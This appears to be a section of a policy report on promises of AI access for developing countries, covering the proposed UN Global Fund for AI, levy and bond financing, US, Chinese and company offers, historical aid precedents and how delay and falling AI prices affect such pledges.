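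## What has been promised and paid for AI

Announcements of AI access for developing countries add up to more than 100 billion dollars, but most of that is investment that companies expect to profit from or money with no clear source. The largest proposed gift is a Global Fund for AI, for which the United Nations wants 3 billion dollars. By 5 December 2026, no government, company or charity appeared to have paid into it. Hardly any of the offers require the recipient to adopt AI safety rules.

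### The UN's proposed fund

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. In September 2024 it proposed a global fund "to put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country would have at least some skills, data, computing power and models. It judged that no existing fund had the size or mandate to do this.

In the same month, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, and in it asked the Secretary-General for "voluntary" financing options. That word ruled out a compulsory charge before the UN began its study, and the European Union had insisted on the same word for the Digital Solidarity Fund.

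The resulting United Nations paper, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposed starting the fund with 1 to 3 billion dollars. That September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a UN meeting in New York that he would "soon begin consultations" with governments and possible funders. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he set the target at 3 billion dollars. According to UN India, he called this less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. That is correct for Alphabet, Amazon or Apple, which each took in more than 400 billion dollars in 2025.

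Governments have moved faster on the advisory body's cheaper ideas than on the fund. A scientific panel on AI started work in February 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July. In *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, Mills (2026) still described the fund as "mooted" on 22 September and questioned whether it would ever have capital. The next Global Dialogue is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

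One part of the plan does exist. On 5 July 2026, AI centres from 19 countries and organisations founded a UN-backed network in Geneva, according to a Chinese-language announcement, Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026). Centres from China, India and Senegal helped lead the preparations, which took nearly two years. The members plan to write shared courses, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange researchers. These contributions are in kind, and the announcement gives no budget. The network could still be useful, since a university can share a course at little cost. But a centre without chips or reliable electricity also needs money.

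### Who would receive the money

The United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers. Those in tier 0 have few specialists, little computing power and unreliable electricity, and most have no national AI strategy. Countries in tier 1 have a small computing facility, perhaps at a university, and are testing AI in fields such as health or farming. Countries in tier 4 can train their own large models. The fund would concentrate on moving a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years, and would close once it had met its goals.

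The report does not list the countries, but according to the report most are likely to be among the 92 UN members that are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If all 92 shared the fund equally, each would get about 11 million dollars from a fund of 1 billion, or about 33 million from a fund of 3 billion. That could pay for a modest computing centre and several years of training, but not for a national data-centre industry.

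Even modest sums could noticeably increase Africa's computing power. Mills cites an estimate by Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that run most AI. At roughly 30,000 dollars each, another 1,000 would cost 30 million dollars, or 1 per cent of the fund's target. Electricity, cooling and staff would add a great deal to that.

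A country would not have to limit dangerous AI or admit inspectors to get a grant from the proposed fund. The report does call for recipients to be able to experiment safely and help set standards, and it mentions "shared normative commitments" in connection with contributions in kind. But the fund is proposed as development aid, and a negotiator who wanted to use it to win support for a safety regime would have to add safety conditions.

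### Ways to fill the fund

Grants from governments and foundations would provide most of the money. The report adds several less usual sources.

| Option | How it would work | What would bind the payer |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Governments and foundations give what they choose | Nothing until they sign an agreement |
| Platform levy | Technology companies donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of transactions | Nothing |
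| Digital-asset contributions | Cryptocurrency exchanges donate a small share of transactions | Nothing |
| AI development bonds | Donors promise yearly payments, and investors advance the money | Legally binding pledges, if copied from vaccine bonds |
| Debt swaps | Creditors cancel debt, and the debtor spends an equal sum on AI | The swap agreement, which binds the debtor too |
| Co-financing | Development banks lend alongside the fund | Loan contracts, under which the recipient repays the bank |

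The bonds would do most to make a pledge hard to break. They would be modelled on a scheme for Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in which donors sign legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years and the World Bank turns them into bonds. Suppose donors promise an AI fund 100 million dollars a year for ten years. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, investors would pay about 811 million dollars for that income today, and the fund could spend it immediately. A donor that later stopped paying would let down investors as well as poor countries, and could damage its reputation as a borrower.

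However, bonds make donors' money available sooner without increasing the total. They also suit vaccines better than chips, because a vaccinated child may be protected for decades, whereas an AI chip is often out of date within about five years. Donors could spend the second half of the decade paying for machines that nobody uses any more. The report suggests bonds for data centres in particular, but they would make more sense for the buildings and power lines, which last longer than the chips.

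A debt swap can free less money for AI than the creditor reports. Cancelling a debt of 50 million dollars frees that amount only if the country was going to repay it. If the country was going to default, the swap obliges it to spend money it would otherwise have kept, and the creditor can still report 50 million.

The report also suggests paying out some grants by results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. A country might get 4 million dollars at the start, 3 million after training 200 people and another 3 million after running a computing centre for a year. This helps protect donors from paying for equipment that nobody uses, but the countries with the weakest administrations are the most likely to miss a milestone and lose the rest of the grant.

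### What the levy would raise

Under the levy, a consortium of large technology platforms would donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions". The report doesn't define these transactions or estimate the yield, which depends on three things:

yearly yield = rate × value of covered transactions × share of that value handled by companies that take part.

The table assumes that every company takes part. The first base is roughly what the world spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025. The second is the combined annual revenue of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The third is businesses' online sales in 43 countries in 2022, as estimated by the UN's trade and development body.

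| Base | Value, in billion dollars | Yield at 0.01 per cent, in million dollars | Yield at 0.05 per cent, in million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 400 | 40 | 200 |
| Revenue of five large companies | 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Online sales by businesses | 27,000 | 2,700 | 13,500 |

If the base were the five companies' revenue, the levy would raise 3 billion dollars in 3 years at the higher rate and in 15 years at the lower one. If only one company joined, with a fifth of that revenue, raising the same amount would take 15 years even at the higher rate. The choice of base matters far more than the choice of rate, because the largest base in the table is more than 60 times the smallest.

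At a meeting in New York in December 2025, Quintin Chou Lambert of the UN's technology office compared the proposed levy with an earlier one per cent scheme, apparently the Digital Solidarity Fund's. According to IT for Change's record, he expected "even a fraction of the 1%" to raise "a tremendous amount of resources". Large cloud companies would barely notice the cost.

The arithmetic supports this for a company that pays on its own revenue. A company with 100 billion dollars of revenue and 30 billion of profit would owe 50 million at the higher rate, about a six-hundredth of its profit. But a payment platform might handle 1 trillion dollars of other people's money and keep 10 billion as revenue. If the levy covered everything it handled, the platform would owe 500 million dollars, or 5 per cent of its revenue, which it would certainly notice. A consortium would probably apply the levy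 only to revenue, which would then raise at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year unless nearly all the largest companies joined.

A low rate has also not been enough to bring in money elsewhere. The Cali Fund's rate on revenue is only twice the levy's higher rate, and companies have paid the fund almost nothing. One advantage of the AI levy is that a handful of companies could agree to pay together and easily see whether the others were paying. The report cites universal service funds and the airline ticket levy as inspiration, but telephone companies and passengers have to pay those. No technology company appears to have offered to start the consortium.

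### Gifts, credits, loans, investments and sales

Outside the UN, promises of AI "access" can be gifts, loans, investments, credits or sales, and a minister could announce 100 million dollars of any of them as AI access. If a donor gives Kenya a data centre worth that much, Kenya owns it and owes nothing. If a bank lends the money, Kenya owns the centre but has to repay the loan. If an American company invests the money in a data centre in Nairobi, the company owns the centre and sells time on it. Credits let Kenyans use someone else's machines until the credits run out, and a sale gives them only what they pay for.

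| Date | Promiser | Form | Sum | Wanted in return | Known payment by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Britain, Canada, the Gates Foundation and others | Gifts | 80 million pounds | Research and training projects | Some grants, total unclear |
| September 2024 | US State Department and eight AI companies | Gifts and credits | Over 100 million dollars | No safety rules | Unclear |
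| February 2025 | Current AI | Gifts | 400 million dollars at launch, 2.5 billion sought | Projects in the public interest | Unclear |
| April 2025 | Africa AI Fund | Public, private and charitable money | 60 billion dollars | Not settled | None known |
| May 2025 | OpenAI for Countries | Investment and sales | No overall sum | Partners' investment, support for American-led AI | Varies by project |
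| July 2025 | US AI exports programme | Sales, some with loans or guarantees | No overall sum | Purchase of American technology | No total known |
| November 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Development and export finance for Africa | 1 billion dollars | Not clear | Unclear |
| February 2026 | UN Global Fund for AI | Mostly gifts | 3 billion dollars | Progress in building AI capacity | None known |
| February 2026 | Microsoft | Investment | 50 billion dollars by 2030 | Customers | Spending under way, total unclear |
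| February 2026 | African Development Bank and UNDP | Loans, grants and private money | 10 billion dollars | No safety rules known | Unclear |
| July 2026 | China | Training and software | No sum | Not stated | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Signatories of the Antalya AI Pledge | Not specified | No sum | Nothing binding | None required |

The oldest gift in the table, which supports AI research and skills, mainly in Africa, came closest to an exchange of money for commitments on AI safety. Britain announced it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. But neither the grants nor the signing of the declaration was conditional on the other, and the declaration imposed no rules on the countries that signed it.

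Current AI, a foundation launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, supports AI projects for public benefit, such as open data sets and tools for checking how systems behave. France, several charities, and companies including Google backed it. It started with promises of 400 million dollars, 16 per cent of what it hopes to raise over five years. Some of its projects may make AI safer, but a government doesn't have to regulate anything to benefit from them, and Current AI also works in rich countries.

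The 2024 American partnership included computing credits and access to models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Joe Biden's government announced it four months before leaving office, and the next government cut foreign aid heavily. The companies may still have kept their part of the promise, but outsiders can't tell without a public account of the credits issued and used.

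The Africa AI Fund is by far the largest promise in the table and one of the least certain. Its backers announced it at a summit in Kigali in April 2025. Three months later, the United Nations report listed it among several announcements and warned that some of them had no clearly identified source of funding. The report added that even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still get nothing. It also listed the European Union's plan to invest 200 billion euros in AI, but that money is mainly for Europe's own industry.

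The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026). The 10 billion is money they hope to mobilise, so it can include private investment and loans that African governments would have to repay.

### American exports and company schemes

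In July 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. Under the order, groups of companies put together packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with diplomacy, loans and guarantees.

Suppose a country buys a package for 200 million dollars with an export loan. Such loans usually cover no more than 85 per cent of the price, so the country pays 30 million at once and borrows 170 million. The companies get the full 200 million, and the country repays the loan with interest. It may be a good purchase, especially if private banks would have charged more for the loan, but the gift is at most the amount the country saves by not borrowing from them.

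The programme's stated purpose is to spread American technology and reduce reliance on systems from rival countries. Packages must include protection against cyberattacks, but the buyer does not have to pass any law on dangerous AI. The main condition is therefore commercial and geopolitical. At a June 2026 summit of Pax Silica, the American-led technology coalition, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg urged governments not to approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He asked them to form partnerships among free-market economies instead of trying to build every part of the technology at home.

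OpenAI for Countries, launched in May 2025, has a similar purpose. OpenAI helps governments build data centres and adapts ChatGPT to their languages and public services. It asked partner countries to invest in its data-centre project, Stargate, and so in continued American leadership in AI, which means some of the money may flow from the recipient to the United States. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is building a very large computing campus in Abu Dhabi. It can afford to invest in Stargate, but a country like Malawi could not.

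Microsoft's planned investment in the Global South is nearly 17 times the UN fund's target. Private investment may also do more than gifts would, as it did with mobile phones. But Microsoft will build mainly where it expects customers. It had already announced 17.5 billion dollars for India alone. The countries in the UN's lowest tier have little to attract Microsoft.

Companies also give some access away. From November 2025 OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription that normally cost 399 rupees a month, or about 54 dollars a year. Google offered customers of Jio, India's largest mobile operator, 18 free months of its paid Gemini plan. These offers probably brought advanced AI to more people than any aid programme has, and the companies made them to win users in a huge market. They complicate a negotiator's job, because Indians received the benefit without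 their government promising anything in return.

### China's offer

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai.

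Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping added specific promises the next day. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries use MAZU, its AI system for weather warnings. Xi did not say how much any of this would cost.

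The training programme is modest. Its 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or about 27 a year for each of the organisation's other 37 founding members as of November, if nobody else received any. At an illustrative 10,000 dollars a place, the whole programme would cost 50 million dollars. The weather system may matter more, and its delivery would be easy to check by counting how many of the 30 countries are using it by a given date. It is also a narrow application that would not help anyone build a dangerous model.

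China's larger contribution is its open-weight models, which users have downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to Xinhua. The models add to China's influence, but they give governments no reason to sign because non-members can use them too.

Membership still grew quickly. Lawmakers in Beijing ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry announced that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation now had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). The organisation was still being set up. Signing probably requires very little of a government, so the number of members is weak evidence of how much access they expect to receive.

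The agreement's aims include AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but China has announced no safety standard that members must meet before they get training or software. Mills finds that WAICO emphasises technology transfer and development more than safety and rights. WAICO also serves China's rivalry with the United States. In his Shanghai speech, Xi promoted open AI for developing countries and criticised American export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*). Like the American programme, China's offer seems to reward countries more for closer ties with one power than for restraint.

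### The Antalya AI Pledge

The Turkish presidency of COP31, the November 2026 climate conference, opened the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* to governments, companies, cities and charities. Those that join commit to making AI's infrastructure cleaner and helping poorer countries use AI against climate change. The fourth commitment is to strengthen financial support and technical infrastructure, "for example by" mobilising "enhanced and equitable access to computing capacity", training and cheap finance.

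Computing power appears only as an example, so a signatory could keep this commitment without providing any. The pledge describes its objectives as voluntary and says they "create no new obligations". Governments can tick further voluntary commitments in an annex. The pledge invites signatories to review their collective progress at each climate conference until 2030. These reviews could embarrass those that do nothing, but without any sums or amounts of computing to compare, signatories can do little more than collect examples.

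The pledge's commitments concern electricity, water, waste and emissions, so a country could keep all of them while a company there used solar power to train a dangerous model.

### Positions at the UN in September 2026

In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

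The United States held that other countries should have the benefits of AI without new global rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it through a new global structure. He offered access on the basis of partnership with the United States, saying, "We want you, our allies and partners, to share in the benefits" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). Trump had also called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this with the positions of other leaders, including Xi.

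In September 2026 the United States, the country with the most AI access to offer, was also the most prominent opponent of a global regime. The proposals described earlier, in which rich countries offer access to win support for safety rules, mostly assume that the United States wants the rules and has to persuade others. No amount of access for Ghana or Peru would have removed the main obstacle, which was American opposition.

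China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against forcing countries to take sides. He urged governments to promote open-source models, according to ABC News. This position appeals to countries that fear American control over chips and hosted models. It also helps Chinese companies, which publish many of the best open-weight models. Promoting open models would be hard to combine with restrictions on who can obtain the most capable ones.

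Developing countries did not all take the same position. Equitable access, control and accountability were prominent themes of the debate. The main group of developing countries had asked for new digital funding in December 2025, but some developing countries also wanted rules. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that "today's hesitation" could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". If Liberia already wants safety rules for its own protection, nobody needs to buy its support, although it may still need help to carry them out. One speech is weak evidence of how many other governments agree.

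Campaigners have asked for more than cheaper access to existing products. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), two civil-society coalitions called for an approach to AI led by the Global South and based on human rights and environmental limits. At the December 2025 meeting in New York, Nandini Chami of the Indian group IT for Change raised the possibility of decentralised public computing and small models designed for particular tasks. According to IT for Change, Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa argued that supplying technology would not be enough without investment in education and other basic needs.

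Matthew McNaughton of Co-Develop, which supports public digital infrastructure, told the same meeting that the golden age of development aid was probably over and that donor countries had little appetite for spending much more. He advised looking for projects in which payers and recipients shared an interest. A weather-warning system might qualify, because it is cheap and advertises the donor's technology, but it is harder to make that case for a general fund for the poorest countries.

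### Calls to slow AI down

In 2026 several leading researchers and company heads called for slower or more closely supervised AI development. A slowdown might deprive poorer countries of some of AI's benefits, or at least delay them, but the best-known calls have concentrated on rules rather than on what to offer those countries in return.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the Security Council for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, ways to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing. He and Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted to prevent AI's power from being concentrated in one company or country, according to ABC News. That aim is related to benefit sharing, but it is not a promise of computing power, model access or money. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 group of large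 economies in 2027. Developing countries in the G20, such as India, Brazil and South Africa, could then ask for access in return for agreeing to those standards.

Two proposals from 2026 described earlier, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* and Stauffacher's, combine safety with benefits, but no government appears to have adopted either as its negotiating position. The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation, which suggests the two leading powers can agree on limited safety measures when both see a direct benefit.

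## What the record predicts for AI and where the comparison fails

Nobody has yet carried out a deal that trades AI access for safety rules, so a forecast has to rely on older arrangements. The table compares twelve of them. Its entries for gain and leverage are judgements.

| Arrangement | Owed or voluntary | Payers' own gain | Recipients' leverage | Who owned the technology | Could outsiders check delivery? | Result |
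|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Solidarity Fund | Voluntary | Small | None | Companies | Partly | About 6 million euros in four years |
| Universal service funds | Owed by operators | Small | None | Companies | Yes | Money came in, much of it stayed unspent |
| French airline levy for Unitaid | Owed by passengers | Small | None | Companies | Yes | Large, steady income |
| 100 billion dollar climate pledge | Voluntary, no shares | Moderate | Weak | Mostly companies | Only with an agreed way of counting | About 30 to over 100 per cent |
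| Green Climate Fund | Voluntary, a sum for each donor | Moderate | Weak | Mostly companies | Yes | 90 per cent or more in two rounds, then large cuts |
| Climate Technology Centre | Voluntary | Small | Weak | Companies | Money yes, technology hardly | Half the planned income |
| Cali Fund | Voluntary | Almost none | Weak once data were online | Open databases, companies | Income yes, use of data no | 7,085 dollars in 20 months |
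| Ozone fund | Owed, agreed shares | Very large | Strong | Companies, often competing | Yes | Probably over 90 per cent |
| IAEA technical cooperation | Voluntary, suggested shares | Moderate | Moderate | Ordinary suppliers | Yes | 95 per cent of a low target |
| Influenza framework | Owed by companies | Large | Strong | Companies | Yes | Companies pay yearly, vaccine promise untested |
| COVAX | Contracts and gifts | Moderate | Weak | A few companies | Yes | About 45 per cent of doses on time |
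| North Korean reactors | Owed under a deal | Large | Strong | Foreign suppliers | Yes | Oil often late, reactors never finished |

Payers were most reliable when each had a known amount to pay. This was true of the ozone fund, the influenza framework and, until the recent cuts, most donors to the Green Climate Fund. Within the Digital Solidarity Fund, founders mostly paid their fixed gifts, while the open-ended one per cent brought in almost nothing. For small sums, a named amount may matter more than a legal duty, since IAEA members voluntarily pay nearly all of their suggested shares.

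Payers have also been more likely to deliver when they stood to gain a lot, though not always. French passengers gain little from the medicines their levy buys, but the law requires them to pay. The United States and its allies had much to gain from North Korea's restraint, but their deal with it still collapsed.

Pledged money arrived more reliably than pledged goods. A treasury can transfer cash by itself, but delivering reactors, vaccines and know-how depends on builders, companies and other governments. Many AI pledges concern chips and models, so the record suggests they will be harder to keep than pledges of money.

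Being able to check delivery did not produce it. Anyone can look up the Cali Fund's balance, and it is still almost empty.

### How much twelve cases can prove

The twelve cases are few and hand-picked, and their features overlap, so they support a rough expectation rather than a measured success rate. On a generous reading, five raised most of the agreed money and put it to use: the ozone fund, the influenza framework, the IAEA's programme, the Green Climate Fund and the French levy. Even in a random sample, five successes out of twelve would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent, and this sample is not random, because researchers write most about famous successes and spectacular failures.

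The ozone fund had agreed shares, a huge gain for its payers, strong recipients, competing suppliers and good records, so nobody can tell from the table which of these mattered most. Five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only twelve cases. The same few governments also pay in most of those cases, so one American election can change several results. And anyone who rates a recipient's leverage after learning the outcome will tend to rate it higher in the successes.

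*International Agreements on AI Safety* cites work by Hoffman and others, who found that treaties had better results when they dealt with trade or finance and included some means of enforcement. The ozone treaty had both trade limits and a fund, while the climate convention has no comparable way to make anyone pay.

### What to expect from each kind of AI promise

The same columns can describe AI promises. The last column is a judgement based on the older cases.

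| AI promise | Owed or voluntary | Giver's own gain | Recipients' leverage | Who owns the technology | Can outsiders check delivery? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary fund | Voluntary | Small | Weak | Companies | Money yes, use partly | Less than half the target |
| Company credits | Voluntary | New customers | Weak, except in large markets | The giver | Only with the company's records | Most issued, perhaps half used |
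| Model access | Voluntary or by contract | New customers, influence | Weak, except in large markets | The giver, or its companies | Yes, with the company's records | Arrives quickly, may not last |
| Compute held in common | Shares that members negotiate | Moderate | Moderate for the host | The joint body, but not the chip designs | Yes | Late and smaller than planned |
| Assessed payments under a treaty | Owed | Large if safety depends on recipients | Strong for a few states | Companies | Yes | 80 to 95 per cent of dues, if the treaty exists |

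The UN's proposed Global Fund for AI looks more like the Climate Technology Centre than the ozone fund. Nobody has divided its $3 billion target among donors. Governments that sign pledges for fixed sums will probably pay most of what they pledge, but those pledges may total well under $3 billion.

Credits are easier to deliver because a cloud company can issue them without buying anything. Whether people use them depends on internet connections, staff and electricity, and problems with these also hampered the laptop and telecentre programmes.

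Model access should arrive fastest, but it depends on decisions that recipients cannot influence. According to Dennis and colleagues, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states in January 2025. One of them was Venezuela, where Google did offer Gemini.

To own compute jointly, several governments must agree on a site, a budget and rules for sharing machine time, and then obtain scarce chips. The uranium bank took thirteen years to stock uranium, a much simpler good than compute.

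Assessed payments have the best record once a treaty is in force, although members can still pay late, as some do with the IAEA's regular budget. They are also the least likely to be adopted soon, because the United States opposes a global AI regime. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes controlled sharing of compute, algorithms and data, and cites the World Trade Organization's provisions on technology transfer as a precedent. Those provisions require rich countries to encourage transfer to the poorest members but set no amount, which is also the weakness of the climate convention's technology article.

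Any of these promises becomes more credible if sharing access also protects the giver. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States shares satellite-tracking data even with China, because a collision in orbit would endanger everyone's satellites. Sharing AI tools that detect disease outbreaks or defend computer networks would similarly benefit the giver.

### Three billion dollars at three delivery rates

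If the UN fund reached its full target and split the money equally, each of the 92 vulnerable countries would get about $32.6 million. The current plan does not make the money conditional on safety rules, but a negotiator could propose that.

Under the joining condition set out earlier, a government should join if the share it expects to arrive, q, exceeds (C + O) / B. B is 32.6 million here, so if the rules cost the government 8 million (C) and staying outside is worth 5 million (O), q must exceed 0.40. The table shows the results at delivery rates of 5, 50 and 90 per cent. One column adds a rival offer worth 10 million, and another assumes that half of the delivered money buys nothing usable.

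| Delivery rate | Fund's income, in million dollars | Per country, in million dollars | Join? | Join despite the rival offer? | Join if half is wasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 150 | 1.6 | No | No | No |
| 50 per cent | 1,500 | 16.3 | Yes | No | No |
| 90 per cent | 2,700 | 29.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The low rate is far higher than the Cali Fund's record, the middle rate matches the Climate Technology Centre's, and the high rate is close to the ozone fund's. A government has to decide whether to join before it knows which rate applies. If it gave the low rate a 50 per cent chance, the middle rate 35 per cent and the high rate 15 per cent, it would expect 34 per cent to arrive. That is below the 0.40 needed to make joining worthwhile, so it would stay out, even though the fund had an even chance of delivering enough.

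The target of 3 billion dollars is also small compared with the cost of frontier AI infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs 38 billion dollars up front and 0.9 billion a year to run. The target would cover about 8 per cent of the up-front cost of one such centre.

### What a two-year delay does

A late payment usually hurts the recipient, but with AI the harm depends on what was promised. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 per cent accuracy fell from 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

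If prices fall 13-fold a year, a million dollars that arrived two years late would buy 169 times as much of the same capability. That factor is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which would make it 25 to 100. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows as a capability ages, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If a capability were already two years old, a million dollars would buy about 22 times as much of it after two more years, or less if the slowing continued.

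Falling AI prices give donors a reason to wait if they promised a fixed amount of work rather than a fixed sum of money. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a donor that promised a million dollars' worth of work at today's level of capability could provide it for about 5,900 dollars after two years. But a clinic without the system would go those two years without screening patients, and the cost of the nurses and electricity it needs would not have fallen by nearly as much.

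Chips improve much more slowly. Since 2023, the chip performance a dollar buys has risen about 49 per cent a year after inflation, or 45 per cent in ordinary dollars, according to Epoch AI. A fund that spends 30 million dollars on chips two years late therefore gets about 2.1 times the performance it would have got on time. But computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and two years at that pace would multiply it by 6.8. The recipient would own a faster machine but less than a third of the share of world compute it would have had without the delay.

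| What the promise fixes | What arrives after two years | Position relative to others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars to spend on a given capability | About 169 times as much, or 25 to 100 on the lower estimate | Everyone else pays the lower price too |
| 30 million dollars to spend on chips | 2.1 times the performance | 31 per cent of the original share of world compute |
| 1,000 chips of a named design | The same performance | 15 per cent of the original share |
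| Use of a named model | The same model | Two years further from the frontier |

Investors disagree about how fast old chips lose their value. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at one to three years, partly because newer chips run models several times faster. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) replies that the hardware physically lasts seven to nine years, and cites university clusters that replaced less than 1 per cent of their chips a year. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for chips from 2020.

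Both sides can be right, because how long a chip stays useful depends on its use. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that developers train their last frontier model on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release. A hospital that runs a small model could use the same chip for much longer. Better software also makes old chips more useful. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so after two years, 1,000 old chips could do training that would have needed about 36,000 at the start.

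Donated second-hand chips are still of little use to a country without reliable power. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that a buyer also needs cooling, networking and people who can run the machines. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. For most poor countries, funding to use AI will probably stay useful longer than funding to own chips. The Center for Global Development similarly considers AI adoption feasible for governments that cannot afford an expensive industrial policy.

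Delay does the most harm to a promise of one particular model. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Suppose a company promises access to a model that is one year behind the frontier, but delivers it two years late. The model is then three years behind, and if open models have kept pace, users can download a better one for free. The promise has become worthless, though no one has formally broken it. Promising a model no more than one year behind the frontier would avoid this, but it would commit the supplier to sharing capabilities that nobody has yet tested for danger.

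### Which differences help and which do not

Model access is more likely to arrive than most of the goods promised in the past, because adding users costs little. A supplier needs computing power for each request but does not have to build a reactor or a vaccine factory in the recipient's country. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) observes that markets have already spread consumer AI widely, but that many places still need more investment in the infrastructure to run AI systems. Suppliers also log requests, so an auditor with access to the logs could count how much each country used.

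Access to a hosted model is also easy to withdraw, unlike a cable or a converted factory. It may be delivered as promised in the first year, but a government whose own obligations last ten years should discount it heavily.

Because supply is concentrated, three companies could reach most of the world if they agreed to provide access, but one refusal would matter far more than one refrigerator maker's refusal did. According to Epoch AI's overview of chips, leaders at most major AI companies want to buy more chips than they can get. A supplier's best customers would therefore compete for any compute it promised to others, as vaccine makers' best customers did for promised doses in 2021.

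Export controls also allow a government to block delivery of promised chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, tightened the rules in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. If a company promised to supply chips for five years to a country that Washington distrusts, the rules could change several times before the promise was fulfilled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total. The threat of exclusion helped bring countries into the ozone treaty, but smuggling weakens that threat for AI chips.

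Strategic rivalry may be the largest difference. India gained no military advantage over the United States from a new refrigerator coolant, but it might gain one from a powerful AI model. Dennis and colleagues expect benefit sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. Early promises about older systems may therefore be kept while the ones recipients care about most are broken.

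*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the ozone treaty's success to scientific agreement about the danger, available alternatives and financial help. It adds that AI develops faster, involves more varied actors and creates more immediate competition. The lack of an alternative matters particularly for the joining condition. A refrigerator works about as well with isobutane, but a country that gives up a frontier model has no harmless substitute. This raises C, so the same promise persuades fewer governments.

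Falling prices help people who want to use AI, but they leave negotiators with less to offer. Cheaper training would also give more countries leverage, though only as the danger spread.

### Remedies and their costs

Donors could pay in advance into the kind of escrow account described earlier, which a neutral body controls. If they borrowed $3 billion at 4 per cent, they would pay $120 million a year in interest, though the account would earn part of that back. The account should hold cash instead of chips, because stored chips would become more outdated each year and cash would buy more computing later. Cash cannot secure an export licence or a place in the queue, so the body would also need contracts that reserve capacity and written agreements from governments to let the chips leave.

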